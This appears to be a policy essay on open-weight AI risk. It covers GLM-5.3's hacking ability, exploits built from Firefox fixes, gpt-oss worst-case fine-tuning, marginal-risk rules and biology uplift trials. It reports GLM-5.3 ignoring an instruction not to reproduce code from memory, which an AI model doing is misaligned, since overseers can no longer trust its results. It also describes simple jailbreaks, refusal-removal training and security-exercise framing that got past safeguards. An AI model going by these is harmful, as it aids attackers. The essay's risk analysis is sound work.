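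The cheating came in separate tests, where Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would count those runs as successes. A defender who gives the model access to company systems has more reason to worry about this disobedience than an attacker, who may not care.

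Test conditions can also change the gaps between open-weight models. Z.ai limited ExploitGym by time, which it calculated from the number of tokens and each model's typical speed. GLM-5.3 generates 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 generates 40, so GLM-5.3 could produce almost three times as much text in two hours. With that limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, Kimi K3 could generate about as many tokens as GLM-5.3 could in two, and it solved 70. At a roughly equal number of tokens, GLM-5.3's lead therefore falls from 2.9 times as many tasks to 1.5 times. A time limit is right if speed matters to the attacker, but a token limit is better for comparing skill.

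### What past lags would have predicted

In July, AISI estimated the hacking lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. Applying that range to Mythos Preview gives a forecast of an open-weight equivalent between 7 August and 7 November 2026. GLM-5.3's weights came out near the start of that period. If Anthropic's near-tie is the right measure, the forecast was correct. By Epoch's index, open-weight models still hadn't reached Mythos Preview's score in late October.

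A forecast based on the trend in scores would have given a much later date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the leaders' trend. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach its level, which means March to June 2027. Epoch's interval for the jump is 3 to 13 months, which widens the range to 7 to 20 months.

The two forecasts differ because only the first assumes that followers repeat the leader's jumps. In this case the follower did jump. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai then took about as long to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview, a defender who had relied on the trend would have been at least six months late.

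One success doesn't make a past lag a reliable forecast, as AISI itself warned. Post-training can raise a model's ability in weeks, without a new base model, but a developer that hasn't prepared suitable exercises may not improve its model at all. It is safer to plan repairs around the short end of the range, because finishing late is much worse for a defender than finishing early.

### Time to adapt

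In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading developer reaches a new ability and when everyone else can afford it. She argues that trying to stop an ability from spreading becomes harder and more intrusive as its cost falls, so governments and companies should instead use the buffer to prepare for the ability to become widely available.

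Defenders lose part of that interval to delays, so the usable head start is

H = L − A − R

where L is the lag between the leading model and a comparable one that attackers can use freely, A is the wait before defenders get access to the leading model, and R is the time they need to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. If H is negative, attackers get the ability before the repairs are finished.

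For Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, L was about 143 days if the two models were equally dangerous. The wait differed greatly between defenders.

| Defender | First access to a comparable model | Time left before GLM-5.3's weights (L − A) |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing member | 7 April | 143 days |
| Ordinary user of Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 80 days |
| Z.ai's selected security partners | 14 August | 14 days |
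| Anyone who had to wait for the weights | about 28 August | none |

If repairs take 90 days, a Glasswing member finishes with 53 days to spare and a Fable 5 user finishes ten days late. The 80 days for Fable 5 users may be an overestimate, because Fable 5's safeguards could also block legitimate security work. Some defenders may therefore not have had the full ability until GLM-5.3 arrived. Z.ai's two-week delay helped, but it was short compared with the time it takes to repair software.

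Restricting access therefore protects some defenders more than others. Glasswing included companies whose software billions of people use, and their repairs help everyone who installs them. But a head start for other organisations doesn't help a small company secure its own software, or protect old devices that no longer get updates.

By Anthropic's account, Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software (Fasano and colleagues). Repairing them has been slower. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

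More than two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, about 4% of the flaws in that ledger were recorded as fixed. This probably understates the repairs, since a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The ledger and the figure of 10,000 may also cover different flaws, so dividing 217 by 10,000 does not give a repair rate. But users still have to install the fixes, and the count does not measure whether they have. Discovery was clearly not the slow part for most flaws in the ledger.

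This weakens the simplest version of the buffer argument. A model that finds flaws faster doesn't shorten R by much if maintainers are already overloaded, and it may add to their queue. More money for maintainers, or tools that help them test repairs, could extend the usable head start more than another month of lag would.

### Exploits from published fixes

Publishing a fix can also create new risk. Attackers can see from the changed code where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the time before users update.

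The test covered six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version and produced a working attack on all six, the fastest in 12 hours. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox research as a whole cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The $1,000 figure is the better estimate for an attacker who already has a working set-up or can get one from someone else, while the total is the better estimate for the first attacker to try.

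The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published, so reading the fixes was not enough. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, even though Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on them. Better prompts or a stronger model might succeed, but the results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break any browser that has a public fix.

This study shows that GLM-5.3 is good enough for one damaging task. It doesn't measure the gap to a closed model, as a benchmark comparison would, but its finding is more useful to a defender than knowing how many months GLM-5.3 lags the frontier.

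The speed of updates now matters a great deal. Suppose that a company publishes fixes at a steady rate and ships all the waiting ones every T days, and that an attacker needs t days to turn a fix into an attack. On average, the attacker can then use each fix against users for

(T − t)² / 2T

days before the update ships. With an attack time of two days, that is 12 days if updates ship every four weeks and 1.8 days if they ship weekly. If the attack time falls to 12 hours, the weekly schedule leaves an average of three days. The time users take to install the update comes on top.

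Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues warn that this may not be fast enough. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the main release more quickly. Keeping fixes private is hard for open-source projects, which normally develop in public.

The study also shows why Glasswing's members were better off finishing early. Before August, turning a published fix into an attack usually took an expert or access to a restricted model, so a fix that users installed before then exposed them to fewer capable attackers than the same fix would in October. Thousands of flaws still await fixes, and for each one, users will be at risk from the time the maintainer publishes the fix until they install it.

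### Safeguards and usable capability

For an attacker, a model's usable capability is what they can get it to do despite its safeguards. Epoch AI noted that, before GLM-5.3, people could get the most advanced hacking abilities only through OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and that it set up systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them that these protections become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

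Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Even at 64%, an attacker with three independent tries would succeed 95% of the time. None of these attacks worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is good evidence that Claude's safeguards protect much better against simple attacks, though a determined attacker might find other ways past them.

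Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. It also chose the attacks and ran the comparison with its own products. The near-tie it reported between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview deserves some caution for the same reason, although a company trying to impress customers is unlikely to want to show that a free model has caught up.

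Other tests also suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Ament and colleagues triggered no refusals or safeguards from any provider, including Z.ai, when they presented their work as a security exercise, which an attacker could also do. Anthropic's main claim, that GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to stop misuse, is therefore credible, but neither study compared GLM-5.3 with a protected closed model.

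### Few known attacks, and open models in defence

There is much less evidence of real harm from GLM-5.3 than of its capability. In October 2026, about two months after the model's weights became public, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, pointed out that nobody had traced serious attacks to it. Its page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month, so lack of interest doesn't explain the absence of traced attacks.

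This is a fair objection to predictions of an immediate disaster, because skilled attackers may not have needed the model and unskilled ones may still lack a target, a working set-up or a way to profit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the release gave support to both sides of the debate over open-weight models.

But the lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that nobody used it in one. An attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and a victim can rarely tell which model helped to write an exploit. Investigations also take time. Watching for a large rise in attacks within weeks of a published fix would give better warning than waiting for proof that a particular model was responsible.

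Open-weight models also help defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Hugging Face used an open model for defence in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Defenders who run a model on their own machines don't have to send sensitive data to another company or worry that a provider's filter will block their work. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit people securing their systems.

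The Firefox study also helped defenders. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

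## OpenAI's gpt-oss and comparison with models already available

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained a private copy to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, then compared it with models that attackers could already use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology. Even after this training, the copy was less capable at hacking than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

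### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated how much harm a model could do by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. This is a poor measure for open-weight models because an attacker can train them to stop refusing. For example, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

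Wallace and colleagues trained the private copy to stop refusing requests and to get better at relevant tasks. Removing the refusals barely affected its general ability. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This assumption leaves out some routes to misuse. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to use.

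Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which represented what an attacker could already download. They also compared it with a version of the closed model o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which refused just 0.7% of the time.

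The comparison with o3 also served as a check against an absolute limit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model weaker than o3 should therefore also be below High. A comparison with OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Agent could not have shown this, because OpenAI was already treating that system as High in biology.

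### Small gains in biology and almost none in hacking

The further-trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, but its lead was clear on only one of the four main tests.

| Biology test | Compared with the other open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point ahead |
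| Errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | Behind |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Level, within the margin of error | Behind |
| Problems in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Clearly ahead | Behind |

Wallace and colleagues also ran four tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. On average, the further-trained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

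In hacking, further training improved the score on professional-level exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, which extra practice at hacking did not fix.

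The case for release was therefore that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's limit, and that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. o3 was close to the limit, which weakens the first argument. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and fell short only on ProtocolQA.

Outsiders also can't check exactly where the limit is. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which was about these criteria. METR's review supports the testing method more than the decision to release the weights, which METR did not assess. METR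 worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days.

### When only one model gets extra training

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with those models. In a comparison of two models, unequal effort can create a gap, hide one or reverse the ranking, as these hypothetical scores show.

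| | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 40% | 48% | B leads by 8 points |
| Extra training for A only | 55% | 48% | A leads by 7 points |
| Extra training for both | 55% | 62% | B leads by 7 points |

B is ahead whenever the two models get equal treatment, but a study that trained only A would report a lead for A. In general,

measured gap = true gap − (uₐ − u_b)

where the true gap is A's full ability minus B's, and each u is the amount by which the test understates that model. In the middle row, uₐ is zero and u_b is 14 points, so a true gap of −7 appears as +7. Equal effort doesn't guarantee that uₐ and u_b are equal either, because the same training may help one model more than the other.

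Whether this error is dangerous depends on the decision. A developer that trains only its own model will tend to overestimate what its release adds, which errs on the side of caution. If a rival model still scores higher without extra training, it is almost certainly more capable, as Wallace and colleagues point out. But when someone is estimating how soon open-weight models will match a closed one, putting too little effort into the open-weight models is dangerous because it makes the lag look longer than it is.

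The asymmetry doesn't explain all of gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench, because the version without extra biology training also beat the other open-weight models there. This result is the best evidence that the release added biology capability beyond what open-weight models already offered, although the test has only 52 questions.

Comparing gpt-oss with other models cannot correct for abilities that the testers failed to bring out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list several possible reasons the tests could have missed some abilities, including small training sets, simple tools and the decision not to restore biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. Missed abilities matter most for the absolute limit, because gpt-oss might be closer to High than its test results show.

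### How much training and harnesses can change a gap

The benefit of extra effort on gpt-oss varied by subject. In biology, most of the gains came from removing refusals and improving web browsing. In hacking, the model never refused and rarely benefited from browsing, and none of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points.

Extra effort can matter far more with other models and tests. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents scored 4.3 times as high as a single agent on a test of software vulnerabilities. The ratio alone doesn't show how capable the team was, since the single agent and the team could have scored 2% and 8.6%, or 20% and 86%. But a developer that tested only a single agent would have missed most of what an attacker using a team of agents could do.

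A harness can also reverse a ranking in practice. In Lee and Brumley's hacking tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly led GPT-5.5 without automatic reminders but trailed it by a wide margin with them, although neither model's parameters had changed.

Further training raised GLM-5.3's hacking scores much more than it raised those of gpt-oss. This is probably because the model Z.ai started from, GLM-5.2, was already much better than gpt-oss at long tasks, and because Z.ai had large practice environments, whereas Wallace and colleagues had 264 exercises. Their result is therefore good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025 but a poor guide to how much a later model could improve.

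In their November 2026 framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues build on this lesson and propose that developers judge a model by the ability a well-resourced user could extract from it through further training, even if the released version is much weaker. The most capable users they consider have private data and resources comparable to a developer's own, which makes them stronger than the attacker in the gpt-oss study. For example, if the limit for a dangerous skill were 60% on some test, a model that scores 45% as released but could reach 62% after further training would be over the limit.

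Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify open-weight models and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them. They want developers to retest a model after material changes to its training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

The rule is based on the right question, but answering it takes a lot of resources. A small developer may be unable to imitate a better-resourced attacker, and even a large one can test only the methods known at the time. If people later find a better harness, they can use it with weights released years before. Developers therefore need some margin between the highest score they can produce and the limit.

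### Removing attack material from training

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit what attackers could extract from the model. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points that the new model would otherwise have gained.

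The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters if an attacker gets only one try. With two independent tries, the filtered model would succeed about 96% of the time. An attacker who can retry safely would therefore lose little, unless most failures are on tasks the filtered model can never do.

There is some reason to expect the gap to survive retraining. Tse and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable protections. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining much better than models patched after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. By contrast, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

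But filtering removes knowledge more reliably than skill. A user can still supply the missing information through a document or a search tool. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for its main customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% is evidence that most of the ability did not depend on the removed material.

The gpt-oss study also suggests that partial filtering may have limited effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After both models were trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues find this partly reassuring, since attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

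An attacker with a developer's resources could probably close a 9.5-point gap in hacking, although one with a small budget might not be able to. The two reported scores don't measure what either version could do after retraining. A direct test would give both versions the same extra training at several budgets. If the gap fell to one point after $10,000 of training, the removal would only have added a small cost for attackers. If the gap was still eight points after $1 million, the removal would meaningfully limit what most attackers could do.

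### The case for comparing with existing models

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models is based on the argument from marginal risk. If attackers can already download a model that is just as useful to them, this argument goes, withholding a new one protects nobody and denies everyone else its benefits. Comparing two models on the same test is also much easier than estimating the absolute chance of a rare catastrophe.

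*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when this logic holds. It is about companies that weaken their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, but most of its conditions also apply to releasing weights. For the logic to hold, attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

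The last condition often fails. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has the reverse success rates. Either model alone completes the attack 9% of the time, but an attacker who uses each model for its better step succeeds 81% of the time. A new model can therefore add a lot of risk even if its average score is no higher than existing models' scores. This is a reason to take gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench seriously even though its other results were ordinary.

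The logic is also weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a second such model may reach people who never used the first.

### How small increases add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If a rule lets each release add 5% to the existing risk, ten releases can add 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, and fifteen can more than double the risk. The table compares this rule with two others, starting from a risk of 100 and assuming that each developer uses its full allowance.

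| Rule | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 5% to the current risk | 163 | 265 |
| Each release may add 5% of the starting risk | 150 | 200 |
| Total risk may never exceed the starting risk by more than 5% | 105 | 105 |

This can happen without anyone approving a noticeable increase. If a test can only detect differences of at least five points, ten releases that each improve by four points will each appear equal to the one before, although the last is 40 points above the starting level. Some of the intervals in the gpt-oss study were several points wide. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High capability without any clear jump, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

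The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it is especially serious for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them, as it could a closed model, if the total risk turns out to be too high. The baseline can move quickly. In hacking, gpt-oss without hints failed on every simulated network in 2025, and less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network.

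Each developer's marginal risk can also be small even when the total risk is very large. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of making its system safe, and the first system built decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so each developer could truthfully say that dropping out would lower the risk by only about three percentage points.

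The compounding calculation leaves out improvements in defence. If better defences cut the total risk by 5% between releases, ten releases that each add 5% leave it slightly below its starting level. But developers who rely on this need evidence that defences are keeping up, which comparing the new model with the previous one doesn't provide.

### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One reply is to keep the comparison but hold the baseline constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With a fixed baseline, the tenth comparison in the earlier example would show the 40 points. The paper found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)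 adds that companies have no shared baseline, so two of them can both report a small marginal risk and mean different things.

Another reply is to set an absolute limit on the risk a developer will accept, whatever other companies have released. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators need a stable limit of this kind before they can use marginal risk safely. In practice the limit is usually a capability level, such as OpenAI's High, because the probability of a catastrophe is so hard to estimate.

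Both replies have the same weakness: one developer's restraint doesn't bind the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes fixed standards as consistent and clear but warns that they could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly observes that one company can freely publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Once one company has done so, another may achieve very little by withholding an equivalent model.

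That is a good reason to use marginal risk when estimating what one company's restraint would achieve, but it doesn't show that the resulting level of risk is acceptable. A fixed limit is still useful after someone has crossed it, because governments and companies then know they need to reduce the total risk by other means, such as faster software repairs or screening of DNA orders.

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to keep standards from falling. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

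### What current rules allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models as a possible baseline. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each still allow for such comparisons in their policies, but under different conditions.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

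The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is easy to meet if that developer has published its model's weights. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any working filter on a closed model would be stronger. The main constraint is therefore the judgement about overall risk, but the clause doesn't specify how large an increase would be meaningful.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, applies a similar idea when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is only one of several factors. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce that it has relied on the comparison or to stay ahead of the other developer.

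Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has the most detailed procedure for marginal-risk arguments. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own model adds little to that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

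The policy uses a fixed baseline in one place, its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold compares what a team could do using the model with what it could do "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so later releases by competitors cannot make a model look less capable by this measure. Those releases can still affect what Anthropic does after a model crosses the threshold, because the company no longer commits to meeting its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong case that they are safe.

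The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Williams and colleagues think its security commitment allows companies to compare their models with open-weight ones when deciding how well to protect their own weights from theft. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model if better weights are free. They find it less clear whether the code allows comparisons with competitors' models for other kinds of risk.

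The code also lets developers skip some requirements, such as evaluation by independent outside experts, for models that are "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, a model must pose no materially greater risk than a reference model that already counts as safe. The developer must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which in practice favours its own earlier models over a competitor's closed ones.

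This clause is stricter than the other comparison clauses because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a model eligible. Repeated use is safe as long as developers compare each new model with the original reference. If each approved model became the next reference, a 1% tolerance per model would allow the risk to grow by about 10% over ten models.

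## Trials of how much AI helps novices in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance is probably an effect of the AI system. Such a trial measures what people achieve with a model, whereas OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss measured what the model could do by itself.

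Few developers have run trials of how much AI helps novices in biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p₀ be the share of the control group that succeeds, and p₁ the share of the group with AI that succeeds. Absolute uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀. Relative uplift is the ratio, p₁ / p₀. The two measures can rank the same two trials in opposite orders.

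| Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3× |
| 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.7× |

A rise in success rate from 1% to 3% is larger as a ratio than a rise from 30% to 50%, but the second rise is ten times as large in percentage points. The percentage-point difference is usually more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The first rise adds 200 successes if 10,000 novices try, and the second adds 20 if 100 trained people try.

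Ratios are also hard to interpret when the control group does very badly or well. When almost nobody in the control group succeeds, one more success in that group can halve the ratio. When the control group does well, the ratio can't be large. For example, if the control group scores 50%, the ratio can't exceed two.

### Anthropic's planning trial

For the release of Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

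The average score was 25% (±13) in the control group, 42% (±11) among people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% (±13) among people with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported relative uplifts of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8× or less as acceptable, and an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, as a significant additional risk. If raw uplift means the difference in scores, no result in this trial could have reached either upper threshold. The control score was 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×, or a raw uplift of 0.75.

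The ratio is also uncertain because the control group was so small. If the control score were 12%, the bottom of its stated margin, Opus 4's uplift would be 5.3×, which is above Anthropic's upper threshold. If it were 38%, the top of the margin, the uplift would be 1.7×, well below the lower threshold. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help from Opus 4 and released the model with stronger protections, which is a reasonable response to this much uncertainty.

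### Questions answered on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. The study came mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People working without AI could still search the internet.

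With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The two ratios are fairly close at low success rates, but the difference grows as success becomes more common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a success rate of 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

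Novices with AI beat the control group on seven of the eight problem sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for the control group and 22% for experts working without AI. The control group did better only on a long virology design task, scoring 58% to the AI group's 53%. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to find and explain the literature.

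Ten people answering many questions provide less evidence than hundreds of people answering one each, so the result for written questions depends heavily on how typical those ten were. Participants also knew which condition they were in. But even the lower end of the interval is a large effect, and for tasks of this kind it is hard to attribute to these limitations alone.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

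*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling part of virus production. They received safety training but no technical instruction.

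The 76 participants in the control group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders, but Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

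Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The relative uplift was therefore 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval runs from a fourfold reduction to more than a doubling, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain, even though the result is often summarised as "no uplift".

Other outcomes slightly favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (P = 0.059). Those who succeeded with AI also tended to succeed earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a relative uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the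 main outcome.

They also found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the AI group than the other group had completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls a similar count a positive trend. Such counts are weaker evidence than they sound, because someone who reaches the fifth step has already completed the first four, so a few people who get far can put their group ahead at many steps.

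### Why the laboratory gave a different answer

On a written task, a participant can get the full benefit of a model's help by copying its answer. In a laboratory, the participant still has to handle the equipment and recognise by eye whether an experiment is going well. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

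Lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked at one core task that began with choosing materials and a method, which could be done on a computer. The original study had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that most people failed at the practical work.

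But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The true rate for everyone might be lower, since people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Still, the models' bad advice clearly explains some of the failures, and a better model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's practical skills.

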